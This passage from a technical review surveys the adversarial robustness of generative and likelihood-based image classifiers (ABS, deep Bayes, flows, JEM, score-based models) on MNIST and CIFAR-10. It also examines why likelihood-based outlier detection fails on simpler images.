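The choice of attack made a large difference in L-infinity. Adversarial examples transferred from other networks left ABS with 73% accuracy, an iterated gradient attack that estimated gradients numerically left 13%, and all the attacks together left 8%. In L2, the two strongest single attacks each left 83%, latent descent left 85%, and all the attacks together left 80%. The closer agreement in L2 is some evidence that the attacks came near the lowest accuracy any attack could reach, though none of them used the exact gradient.

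Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, found a way to recover the gradient. The search for a code is a chain of gradient steps, so the code it reaches is a function of the image, and an attacker can in principle differentiate through the whole chain. But the chain is long, so this takes a lot of computation and the gradient is likely to vanish. Chen and colleagues therefore let the search finish, take five steps back from the best code, then take five steps towards it again and differentiate through only those last five.

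They tested this attack on ABS models that distinguish the digits 3 and 5, using 100 images. These are the average L2 perturbations, halved because the experiment used pixel values from −1 to 1:

| Numbers in each code | Latent descent | Attack with recovered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.08 | 2.43 |
| 16 | 2.83 | 2.07 |
| 32 | 2.67 | 1.95 |

With codes of eight numbers, the size that Schott and colleagues used, the new attack needs perturbations about a fifth smaller than latent descent. Missing gradients had therefore made latent descent look stronger than it was. But this does not show that the original 80% was badly inflated, since Schott and colleagues had also used other attacks. Their combined median for ABS was 2.3, although the two experiments used different networks and numbers of classes. Despite their paper's title, Chen and colleagues conclude that ABS is still about as robust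 as an adversarially trained network.

The table also shows that longer codes made ABS easier to attack. With codes of 32 numbers, the autoencoder trained on 3s could reproduce attacked images of 5s, and vice versa. A more flexible autoencoder lowers d, the distance to the closest image that the wrong class can generate, and therefore the bound derived above. Chen and colleagues call the codes that produce such images "holes" in the latent space. They tried to exclude these holes by favouring codes that are common in the training data, but this did not significantly improve robustness.

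### Deep Bayes

Li and colleagues call their classifiers deep Bayes. They compared four generative variants, which relate an image, its label and a hidden code differently. In GFZ and GFY, the decoder generates the image from both the code and the label. In GBZ and GBY, it uses only the code, which acts as a bottleneck. Models whose names end in Y draw a label first and then a code conditional on that label, while those ending in Z draw the code first and predict the label from it. ABS has the same structure as GFY.

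The fully generative versions that they tried on CIFAR-10 labelled fewer than half of its clean images correctly. For a test on photographs, they therefore used only the airplanes and frogs, on which the four variants reached about 90%. They attacked the 1,577 test images that every classifier in the comparison had labelled correctly. The attacker could differentiate through the classifier but did not know about the detector. These are the accuracies that remained:

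| Variant | MNIST, PGD at 0.3 | MNIST, MIM at 0.3 | Airplanes and frogs, PGD at 0.1 | Airplanes and frogs, MIM at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 7.7% | 9.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| GFY | 5.5% | 6.7% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| GBZ | 30.8% | 5.0% | 65.6% | 37.6% |
| GBY | 8.9% | 1.5% | 25.2% | 14.4% |

On MNIST, only GBZ keeps its accuracy above 10% under PGD, and MIM reduces that to 5%. No variant is therefore robust at this budget, but the paper claims that the generative variants generally resisted attacks better than discriminative classifiers built from similar parts. Two of those discriminative classifiers failed on MNIST even against FGSM at 0.2.

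The perturbation budget of 0.1 for the airplane and frog images is about three times the usual 8/255, and the changes are visible. At a budget of 0.05, GBZ had 83.9% accuracy under PGD, and the other three had about 68%.

Detection also worked better on digits than on photographs. With thresholds that reject 5% of clean training images, marginal and logit detection caught the successful attacks on MNIST at attack budgets of 0.3 and above. On airplanes and frogs, both methods failed at a budget of 0.1, where attacks often succeeded. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model's likelihood, which measures squared error pixel by pixel and is poorly suited to photographs.

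Divergence detection with the KL divergence caught more than 95% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST. This attack stops as soon as the image is misclassified, which leaves the two leading classes almost tied, and the rule flags that kind of uncertainty. Pushing the image further past the decision boundary would not leave this near-tie.

Li and colleagues checked whether faulty gradients explained their results by running attacks that do not use the classifier's gradient. One of them, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the class scores. On MNIST, GBZ had 79.0% accuracy under SPSA and 29.7% under PGD in the same comparison. They concluded that faulty gradients were unlikely to explain the robustness.

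But the comparison shows only that the gradient contains useful information, and PGD may still have used it badly. Deep Bayes samples random codes, which makes its gradient noisy. In a later test that accounted for this sampling, accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell from 57.4% to 35.5% for GBZ and from 35.9% to 22.0% for GBY.

### Attacking the classifier and detector together

That later test also included an attack on the detector, using PGD with the usual penalty for detection. A heavier penalty puts more weight on evading the detector. The table shows the results for GBZ with logit detection on MNIST, at a budget of 0.2. The last column, calculated for this report from the other two, gives the share of all images that were misclassified and not detected.

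| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Wrong and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

At a weight of 1, the attack both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on more than a fifth of the images. An attacker who tried several weights on each image would do at least as well. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attack cannot do both at once, emphasising that evading the detector makes it harder to fool the classifier.

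Results on airplanes and frogs are much worse. At a budget of 0.1, the same kind of attack left GBZ with about 60% accuracy and GBY with about 30%. Logit detection caught only about 6% of the attacks on GBZ and 1% of those on GBY. GBZ therefore mislabeled about a third of the images without the attack being detected, and GBY more than two thirds.

Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10,000 barely changed these figures. The researchers suspect that the attack kept finding the same "hole", a region close to real images where the model's density is wrongly high.

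### How the re-evaluation broke deep Bayes

Li and colleagues built deep Bayes classifiers for all ten classes of CIFAR-10, using features from VGG16, a standard discriminative network. They passed each image through part of the trained network and modelled the resulting features instead of the pixels. Accuracy on clean images was around 90%. In their tests, these hybrids resisted L-infinity attacks much better than VGG16 alone, and logit detection worked better than it had on pixels. Features from the ninth convolutional layer gave more robust generative classifiers than those from a later layer.

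In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including GBZ. They saw it as a warning sign that GBZ's accuracy on MNIST had not fallen to zero in the original results, even at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than chance.

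Running PGD for longer did not strengthen the attack, but trying thousands of random perturbations brought accuracy on MNIST below 50%. The random perturbations worked because GBZ samples its codes randomly. It mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same clean image repeatedly until the label came out wrong. Sampling more codes would fix this but make classification slower.

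To build a more reliable attack, Tramèr and colleagues examined the four terms that make up each class score in GBZ. Three of them, including the image reconstruction error, varied little from class to class. The only term that mattered was the fourth, which measures how well a small network predicts the label from the code. GBZ, the most robust of the generative variants, therefore classified images mostly through a discriminative component.

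They ran PGD on this term alone and averaged over 100 random codes instead of 10. Accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The MNIST result is hardly new, since MIM had already reduced GBZ's accuracy to 5.0% in the original paper. More importantly, KL divergence detection, which they chose as the best of the three rules, caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though they did not design the attack to evade it.

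They then attacked the classifier and detector together. On CIFAR-10, they altered each image until its VGG16 features matched those of a clean image from another class:

minimise ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(t)‖²

Φ is the part of VGG16 that computes the features, and t is the clean image. This attack succeeded every time. The MNIST attack used PGD on the label term and stopped as soon as the image also passed the detector. Each attacked image succeeded with 90% probability over the random codes, and fixing the random seed raised this to 100%.

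Tramèr and colleagues did not attack marginal or logit detection. This matters little on CIFAR-10, because both rules would also work from the features, and an image whose features closely match those of a clean frog gets nearly the same likelihoods as the frog. On MNIST the model works directly on pixels, so an attacker can't rely on matching features this way, and the two rules have been tested only against Li and colleagues' own attack. Tramèr and colleagues leave whether their methods carry over to ABS as an exercise for readers.

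### A normalizing flow with a likelihood threshold

Fetaya and colleagues attacked a likelihood-threshold detector directly, using their two MNIST flows and a threshold of 1.4 bits per dimension, which every clean test digit passes. They adapted both of their attacks to the detector. For Carlini–Wagner, they added a penalty to the objective, as Li and colleagues had done with PGD. For the boundary attack, they had the classifier assign anything below the likelihood threshold to an eleventh class, "non-image", and required the attack to produce an image classified as a chosen digit.

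The table shows how often each attack produced a wrong label without detection, within an L2 budget of 1.5. The figures in brackets count all wrong labels, including those the detector caught.

| Attack | Reweighted flow | Split-prior flow |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ignoring the detector | 0% (100%) | 1% (100%) |
| Carlini–Wagner, adapted to the detector | 17% (100%) | 14% (100%) |
| Boundary attack, ignoring the detector | 43% (82%) | 36% (80%) |
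| Boundary attack, adapted to the detector | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

Without the detector, neither flow is at all robust at this budget, while ABS kept 80% accuracy. Almost all the protection comes from the likelihood threshold, which stops most Carlini–Wagner attacks even when the attacker knows about it.

Surprisingly, the boundary attack does worse after it is adapted to the detector. The ordinary version can start from random noise, but the detector rejects noise, so Fetaya and colleagues started the adapted version from a real image of the target digit. It then has to approach the original image without entering a region of low likelihood. On MNIST, such regions separate the digits, so the search gets stuck. The ordinary attack can cross them and sometimes ends at an image that the detector accepts.

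The 0% therefore reflects a failed search, because undetected adversarial examples exist for at least 43% of the digits with one flow and 36% with the other. The ordinary boundary attack found them. An attacker who knows the threshold could run that attack and check whether the result passes the detector. With the detector included, robust accuracy is at most 57% and 64%, respectively.

A stricter threshold might detect more attacks. An average clean digit can become roughly 300 to 400 bits less likely, depending on the flow, before the detector rejects it. Rejecting 5% of clean images, as Li and colleagues do, would reduce this margin, but Fetaya and colleagues do not report results for other thresholds.

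### In what sense MNIST models are robust

The best-supported claim is that ABS usually keeps the right label under L2 changes of up to 1.5 and L0 changes of up to 12 pixels, at least against the attacks tried so far. The evidence for detection is weaker. A likelihood threshold makes attacks on MNIST harder, but researchers have found undetected adversarial examples for a large minority of digits.

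When attacks on ABS succeed, many of the resulting mistakes are reasonable. Schott and colleagues found that the smallest successful perturbations often produced images between two digits, which a person might also hesitate over. Li and colleagues saw the same with Carlini–Wagner attacks on their generative classifiers, where many 4s came to resemble 9s. A detector could reasonably reject such images as ambiguous, but misclassifying one is weak evidence of a defect in the model.

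The L0 results raise the opposite concern. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changing 25 pixels can change which digit people see. The best attack on Binary ABS changed a median of 36 pixels. Either the attack misses smaller perturbations that would work, or Binary ABS keeps the old label on some images that people would now read as a different digit.

MNIST also makes robustness easier to achieve. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, kept 53% accuracy at the L2 budget of 1.5, compared with 35% for the adversarially trained network. Pixel distance alone therefore gives some protection on these digits. It is much less reliable for judging the content of photographs, and ABS, which relies on the same distance, reached only 54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images in a preliminary test.

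## Attack experiments on CIFAR-10

Likelihood-based classifiers have done much worse under attack on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. A flow with a likelihood threshold, an energy-based model and a score-based classifier all failed on most or all of their test images when attacked with perturbations no larger than usual.

The tests measured different things. Fetaya and colleagues attacked a classifier and its detector together. Another group attacked only the likelihood of flow models that had no classifier. The attacks on energy-based and score-based models targeted only the classifier, which could not reject any images.

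### A flow with a likelihood threshold

The flows that Fetaya and colleagues attacked are the two from their accuracy experiments, one with a reweighted label loss and one with a split prior. Both label about 84% of clean images correctly. They are versions of Glow, a widely used flow whose main building block is the coupling layer. This layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

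a′ = a

b′ = s(a) b + t(a)

Small networks compute the scales s(a) and shifts t(a). The layer is easy to invert because a passes through unchanged, and it adds the sum of log |s(a)| to the log-likelihood. The CIFAR-10 flows have four levels with 16 blocks each.

The attacker may change an image by an L2 distance of at most 33/255, or about 0.13. Changing 1,089 of the image's 3,072 values by one step each on the 0 to 255 scale reaches the limit. This limit is about a quarter of the 0.5 commonly used for CIFAR-10 and less than a tenth of the 1.5 allowed on MNIST. The detector uses the strict threshold of 4.0 bits per dimension, which 21.4% of clean test images fail.

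Fetaya and colleagues adapted both attacks to the detector as they had on MNIST. They added a likelihood penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack, and they started the boundary attack from a real image and kept it above the detector's threshold. The table shows how often each attack produced a wrong label without being detected.

| Attack adapted to the detector | MNIST, L2 budget 1.5 | CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.13 |
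|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary attack | 0% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the adapted boundary attack can approach the original image until it is within the perturbation budget, because the flows have no regions of low likelihood between classes. Even a plain blend of two images passes the detector. On MNIST, low-likelihood regions between the digits blocked the attack.

The Carlini–Wagner attack starts from the original image and follows gradients to change the label while evading the detector. This may be difficult because a flow's likelihood can fall by thousands of bits after a tiny change to the pixels, as the experiments below show. A step that helps change the label could then trigger a large penalty, and the next steps would mostly undo that step. Whatever the cause, the low success rate reflects a failed search, since the boundary attack found an undetected adversarial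 example within the budget for every image.

If Fetaya and colleagues had run only the Carlini–Wagner attack, their detector would have seemed to protect at least 94% of images. If they had run only the adapted boundary attack, it would have seemed to protect all images on MNIST. Neither attack is stronger in general, so a fair test needs both. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues, who had reported similar robustness on airplanes and frogs, did not try a boundary attack.

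The likelihoods of clean images showed only that the threshold is loose enough to allow a change of label. The attack shows that a small perturbation, of length 0.13, can produce one.

### Making real images look unlikely, and noise look likely

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, ran PGD on the log-likelihood instead of a classification loss, either to lower the likelihood of real images or to raise the likelihood of noise. Their flows did not model classes, so these experiments don't test misclassification.

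A Glow model gave clean CIFAR-10 images an average of 3.4 bits per dimension. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to one step out of 255, the average rose to 6.3, which lowers an image's log-likelihood by about 8,900 bits. With a limit of two steps, the average was 14, and with four steps it was 320.

With a budget of eight steps, the average was two million bits per dimension. This figure is unreliable, because Pope and colleagues found that repeated evaluations varied at budgets of eight or more but hardly varied at smaller ones. A few extreme values probably dominate the average, since the value for one frog image rose only from 1.6 to 150 at the same budget.

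Random noise lowered the likelihoods much less than the attack did. On photographs of faces, a flow called RealNVP assigned 2.9 bits per dimension to clean images, 5.8 to images with random noise of up to eight steps, and 24.9 to attacked images.

Pope and colleagues explain this sensitivity with a Gaussian model. If an input lies at the mean, a perturbation of length ε in a direction with variance λ lowers the log-likelihood by

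ε² / (2λ)

A perturbation of a given length therefore lowers the log-likelihood most in the direction in which the data vary least. A perturbation of length 0.1 lowers it by 0.005 nats in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but by 50 nats where the standard deviation is 0.01. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so adding even a faint chequered pattern lowers the log-likelihood a lot.

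The layers of a deep flow can magnify the effect. A disturbance that grew by 12% in each of 64 layers would end up about 1,400 times as large. A Gaussian log-likelihood falls with the square of the distance from the centre.

A detector will wrongly reject a real image if an attacker lowers its likelihood enough. A change of one step per value would make the average image fail a threshold of 4.0. Fetaya and colleagues count a rejected attack as a success for the defence, but an attacker who can get ordinary images rejected can still make the system useless. Pope and colleagues give the example of a hospital that might use likelihood to flag abnormal medical scans.

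Raising the likelihood of noise leads the detector to accept an image it should reject. Starting from random pixel values, the attack reached 4.2 bits per dimension on one image that still looked like noise. The image's log-likelihood is about 2,500 bits lower than that of the average clean image, so Pope and colleagues are generous in describing such values as on a par with those of real images. But 4.2 is only just outside the threshold of 4.0 that Fetaya and colleagues used for their own flows.

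### Training flows on attacked images

As a remedy, Pope and colleagues trained flows on images whose likelihood an attack had already lowered, and repeated the attack as the model changed. In a hybrid version, half of each training batch consisted of clean images. These are the average bits per dimension for Glow on CIFAR-10, for attack budgets in steps of 1/255:

| Training | No attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
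|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Attacked images only | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

The Gaussian model shows why clean images become less likely. When the variance is the same in every direction, training on attacked data leaves the mean in place and increases the variance. If the variance ends up V times as large, an attack lowers the log-likelihood by only 1/V as much as before. The cost on clean data is

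½ (log V + 1/V − 1) nats per dimension

Doubling the variance therefore halves the sensitivity and costs about 0.14 bits per dimension.

Hybrid training removes the extreme values and adds only 0.2 bits per dimension on clean images. But a one-step change still raises the average from 3.6 to 4.7 bits per dimension, an increase of about 3,400 bits per image, so a threshold just above the clean average would wrongly reject many of the changed images.

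This training also probably would not help detect adversarial examples, because it teaches the model to assign high likelihood to perturbed images, and a threshold can detect them only if their likelihood is low. Samples from a flow trained on attacked images were about as unlikely under the original flow as attacked images were, which suggests that the retrained flow had learned to model both the photographs and the perturbations. The figures for the retrained flows cover only attacks that lower the likelihood, so they do not show whether noise could still pass as a real image.

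### What a joint energy-based model optimises

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed the joint energy-based model (JEM), which reads a classifier's logits f(x,y) as unnormalised log densities:

log p(x,y) = f(x,y) − log Z

log p(x) = log Σ exp f(x,y) − log Z

The sum is over the labels, and Z is an unknown constant. Adding 5 to all of an image's logits would leave the label probabilities of an ordinary classifier unchanged, but in JEM it also makes the image about 148 times as likely.

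Training maximises log p(x) + log p(y|x). The label term is the usual classification loss, which the network can compute exactly. For the image term, training raises the density of real images and lowers the density of images that the model generates. To generate an image, the procedure starts from random noise or a stored earlier sample and takes 20 steps towards higher density, adding a little noise at each step. Training this way is unstable, and the researchers repeatedly had to restart it after it diverged.

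JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, versus 95.8% for a standard network of similar design. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained it on log p(x|y), accuracy fell to 30.1%. Computing the label term separately and exactly therefore seems essential to JEM's accuracy, much as the flows needed extra weight on the label.

They suggested that JEM could also repair attacked images. Before classifying an image, JEM takes a few sampling steps towards higher density, which might move an adversarial example back towards images like those it was trained on. They tested JEM with 0, 1 and 10 of these steps.

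Their attacks on JEM tested only classification. On 300 images they ran PGD with 40 iterations and 20 random starts, and let the attacker differentiate through the refinement steps. Since refinement is random, they averaged the classifier's output over five runs. They also ran a boundary attack, starting it from an image of another class because starting from noise often failed. JEM was far more robust than a standard classifier in these tests, and more refinement steps made it more robust still.

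A separate test used JEM's log p(x) to detect outliers among unattacked images. Its AUC ranged from 65 to 75 when distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from three other image datasets and from blends of CIFAR-10 images. JEM's density is therefore a modest detector of average-case outliers, but these experiments do not show whether it can detect attacks.

### JEM under stronger attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search rather than gradients. The table compares JEM's originally reported robust accuracy with Croce and Hein's results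 on the full test set, for two L-infinity budgets.

| Refinement steps | Original, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Original, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 6.36% | 50.8% | 42.55% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 8.15% | 67.1% | 45.49% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 9.92% | 72.6% | 47.97% |

Most of the apparent benefit of refinement disappears under Croce and Hein's attacks, even though they reused the adversarial examples found for JEM without refinement. At 8/255, ten refinement steps restored the correct classification of fewer than 4% of all images. An attack designed for the refined versions might reduce their accuracy further.

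Grathwohl and colleagues had tried a similar transfer and concluded that it did not work well. The results probably differ because the attacks produced different kinds of examples. Grathwohl and colleagues' version of PGD looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, which leaves an image barely across the decision boundary, where a small refinement can bring it back. Croce and Hein's main attacks could use the whole perturbation budget to push an image further across. Their smallest-perturbation attack left the refined versions with about 63% accuracy at 8/255, and they warn that it is unsuitable for randomised classifiers for this reason.

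The original paper also argued that JEM's gradients were not masked, because PGD had beaten the gradient-free attacks. As with deep Bayes, this does not show that PGD used the gradients well. Gradient-free attacks are also easy to beat here. At 8/255, JEM without refinement kept 73.12% accuracy under Square Attack, but 7.19% under one of the improved PGD attacks alone.

A stronger attack may not have been necessary. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) measured 6.11% accuracy for JEM under ordinary 20-iteration PGD at 8/255. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) report 8.20% under AutoAttack on 512 images, and 26.37% for an L2 budget of 0.5.

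JEM has some robustness that ordinary training does not provide. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, a standard network kept only 0.12% accuracy at 8/255. At 4/255, JEM still labels more than 40% of images correctly, even under AutoAttack.

### Why energy training adds so little

Grathwohl and colleagues expected JEM to be robust partly because its training resembles adversarial training. Both procedures follow a gradient to create new images and then adjust the network's response to them. But Zhu and colleagues point out that the two procedures move in opposite directions. An energy-based model's sampler moves toward images with a high density, and training then lowers the density there. Adversarial training raises the density under the correct label at points near real images where an attack has found it to be low. JEM's sampler moves away from such points, so its training has little opportunity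 to correct the density there.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked a standard classifier by lowering only the logit of the correct label, which corresponds to log p(x,y) in JEM. This reduced accuracy to 0.11%, almost the same as under an ordinary attack. Adding adversarial training to the energy-based model raised its robust accuracy from 6.11% to 30.55%, so most of the final robustness came from adversarial training.

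Training the energy model better has not had a similar effect. *JEM++* (2021) improved JEM's accuracy and stability, but found about the same robustness under PGD, which was still below that of adversarially trained classifiers. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) found that more sampling steps during training could reduce robustness. Longer sampling produces images closer to real ones, and training then lowers the density at those images, so the density falls more sharply around real data.

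A sharp fall in likelihood could help a detector, because slightly altered images would then be unlikely. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), which seeks to combine the strengths of energy-based models and adversarial training, describes adversarial examples as belonging to the low-density regions that an energy-based model should learn. Adversarial training instead tries to keep the correct label likely at those points. Either approach can defend against an attack, but a study that measures only classification misses the benefit of making attacked images unlikely.

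Another hybrid, HybViT, trains a diffusion model for p(x) alongside an ordinary classifier for p(y|x). At test time, it labels images with the classifier alone, so the diffusion model can affect a label only through what the network learned in training. Chen and colleagues list its accuracy as 95.90% on clean images and 0% under attack in both norms.

### The score-based classifier

Zimmermann and colleagues also attacked their accurate score-based classifier, which follows a differential equation from the image to noise once for each label. With x(T) as the noise at the end of the path, the log-likelihood is

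log p(x|y) = log p(x(T)) + ∫ ∇·v(x(t), t, y) dt

The velocity v is the speed and direction in which each point moves, and its divergence ∇·v measures how quickly the volume around the point expands. The integral runs from t = 0 (the image) to t = T (the noise).

To attack the classifier, they needed the gradient of this whole calculation with respect to the original pixels. They used the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards and avoids storing every intermediate step. The divergence already contains derivatives of the network, so its gradient requires second derivatives. They confirmed that the gradient matched numerical estimates from small changes to the input, so an error in it is unlikely.

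One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a graphics processor, so the experiment used only 216 images. PGD succeeded on all of them, both with an L-infinity perturbation limit of 8/255 and with an L2 limit of 0.5. If the images were a random sample, this result would still put the true robust accuracy below about 1.4% with 95% confidence.

For comparison, they list an adversarially trained network by Rebuffi and colleagues with 82.32% robust accuracy in L-infinity and 66.56% in L2. These two figures are almost certainly swapped. Chen and colleagues tested networks from the same work, each in the norm it was trained for, and found 63.28% in L-infinity and 81.05% in L2. A swap would not affect the score-based classifier's results, which are 0% in both norms.

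Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two reasons why the robustness of ABS on MNIST did not carry over to CIFAR-10. First, ABS relies on pixel distance, which suits digits better than photographs. Second, ABS encodes an image in only eight numbers, while the score-based model turns a CIFAR-10 image into noise that keeps all 3,072 of its dimensions. Chen, Xie and Zhu had found ABS easier to attack with longer codes and proposed that a robust generative classifier needs a short code. No one has tested either explanation directly on CIFAR-10.

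They rule out another explanation, that their score-based classifier fails because it gives blended images too high a likelihood. It usually gives blends a lower likelihood than real images, yet it misclassifies every attacked image. This conclusion about classification is sound, but it does not contradict Fetaya and colleagues, who used the likelihood of blends to explain why attacks escaped detection. The classifier had no rejection threshold, so its 0% accuracy does not show whether a detector could have caught the attacks.

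## Blended images and the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 flow models of Fetaya and colleagues accept pixel-by-pixel averages of two photographs, and on average assign them a slightly higher likelihood than real images. These blends are average-case outliers that should be easy to reject, since real photographs rarely look like two superimposed scenes. Researchers had already found a similar failure in generative models trained without class labels.

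### Foreign images that score as likelier

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on one dataset and measured the likelihood of images from another. A Glow flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave CIFAR-10 test images an average of 3.46 bits per dimension and gave images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, an average of 2.39. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the average SVHN image was about 3,300 bits likelier than the average CIFAR-10 test image.

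The likelihoods of the whole SVHN dataset were shifted upwards, so the gap was not caused by a few unusual images. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way, and averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. Images of a uniform colour had the highest likelihoods, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

The failure depends on which dataset the model was trained on. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) measures how well likelihood separates pairs of datasets. The table gives the AUC, which is the percentage chance that the model assigns a higher likelihood to a random image from the test set of its training dataset than to a random image from the other dataset. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and CelebA contains photographs of faces.

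| Training data | Foreign data | Flow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1 | 36.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3 | 24.0 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 100.0 | 99.6 |

Likelihood detects outliers well when the training images are simpler than the outliers, but it fails badly when the training images are more complicated. MNIST digits are among the simplest images researchers use, so a model trained on them is rarely tested on anything simpler. Good outlier detection on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on photographs.

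Better generative models have not solved the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared flows of several sizes trained on CelebA and found no strong link between how well they modelled faces and how well they detected CIFAR-10 images. It also reports that a diffusion transformer, a newer type of model, can fail catastrophically at this task.

### Why simple images score well

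Nalisnick and colleagues first explained the gap by variance. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average images, but SVHN pixel values vary 11% to 21% less, depending on the colour channel. Approximating the log-density by a quadratic around the shared average gives

average log p on SVHN − average log p on CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ Σ hᵢ (vᵢ − wᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the curvature of the log-density in direction i, and vᵢ and wᵢ are the variances of SVHN and CIFAR-10 in that direction. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. Moving all pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets, as this account predicts.

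Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the explanation by adding faint random noise to SVHN. The noise barely changed the pixel variance, which rose from 0.05023 to 0.05027 and stayed well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10. Even so, the noisy house numbers became less likely than CIFAR-10 images. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but its other figures fit only if that is the standard deviation, about 1.6 steps on the 0–255 scale.)

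Lu and colleagues conclude that variance cannot explain the gap. Their experiment rules out an explanation based on a simple comparison of pixel variances, but the quadratic formula can still fit the result if the curvature differs between directions. Random noise adds variance in every direction, including the directions in which photographs hardly vary, where the log-density falls most steeply.

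A second explanation is that likelihood mostly measures how complicated an image is. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) estimated an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across a dozen datasets was below −0.9. In a controlled test, they replaced square blocks of random noise with each block's average colour, and the likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew from one pixel to the whole image.

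They then corrected for complexity by subtracting the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high score means the general-purpose compressor encodes the image unusually well compared with the trained model. With Glow, the correction raised the AUC for SVHN from 8.3 to 95.0. For CIFAR-100, whose images are much more similar to CIFAR-10's, the AUC rose only from 58.2 to 73.6 with Glow and barely changed with PixelCNN++, from 52.6 to 53.5. Part of Glow's improvement on CIFAR-100 probably comes from overfitting, because the corrected score also separated CIFAR-10's test images from its training images, with an AUC of 61.8.

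The correction can also make detection worse. When Kamkari and colleagues applied it to a flow trained on SVHN, the AUC for detecting CIFAR-10 images fell from 98.7 to 77.1. Plain likelihood had worked well there because CIFAR-10 images are more complicated than SVHN's, and the correction removed much of that difference.

A model can give simple images higher likelihoods without being trained on simple images. Lu and colleagues trained Glow on a single picture, the one in the CIFAR-10 training set to which the original model gave the lowest likelihood. The new model still ranked the test images much as the original did, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two stages of training. Part of this tendency comes from Glow's design, since even an untrained Glow's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the trained model's. PixelCNN++ kept its ranking when trained on the least likely tenth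 of the images, but not when trained on one image, where the correlation was only 0.13.

One possible cause is that the models learn features that nearly all images share. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) found that flows rely far more on correlations between nearby pixels than on what the picture shows. A flow that predicts each pixel from its neighbours will predict the pixels of a smooth house number even better than those of a detailed photograph of a frog. Diffusion models have a similar weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the part of the ELBO that comes from low noise levels, where the model restores fine detail.

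### High density with almost no probability

Complexity describes which images get high likelihoods, but it doesn't explain why a model that assigns such high likelihood to images of house numbers never generates any. The typical set offers an explanation, because the densest region of a distribution can be so small that samples almost never fall there.

In their later work on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues tested this idea on batches of images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, their two-sided test flagged 42% of batches of two SVHN images, every batch of ten, and about 1% of clean batches. But an attacker may submit just one image, and the test can fail even on large batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same likelihoods as faces, so no test based on average likelihood could separate them.

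The theory also assumes that log-likelihoods cluster around their average. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of distributions. The distribution of natural images may not belong to any of them.

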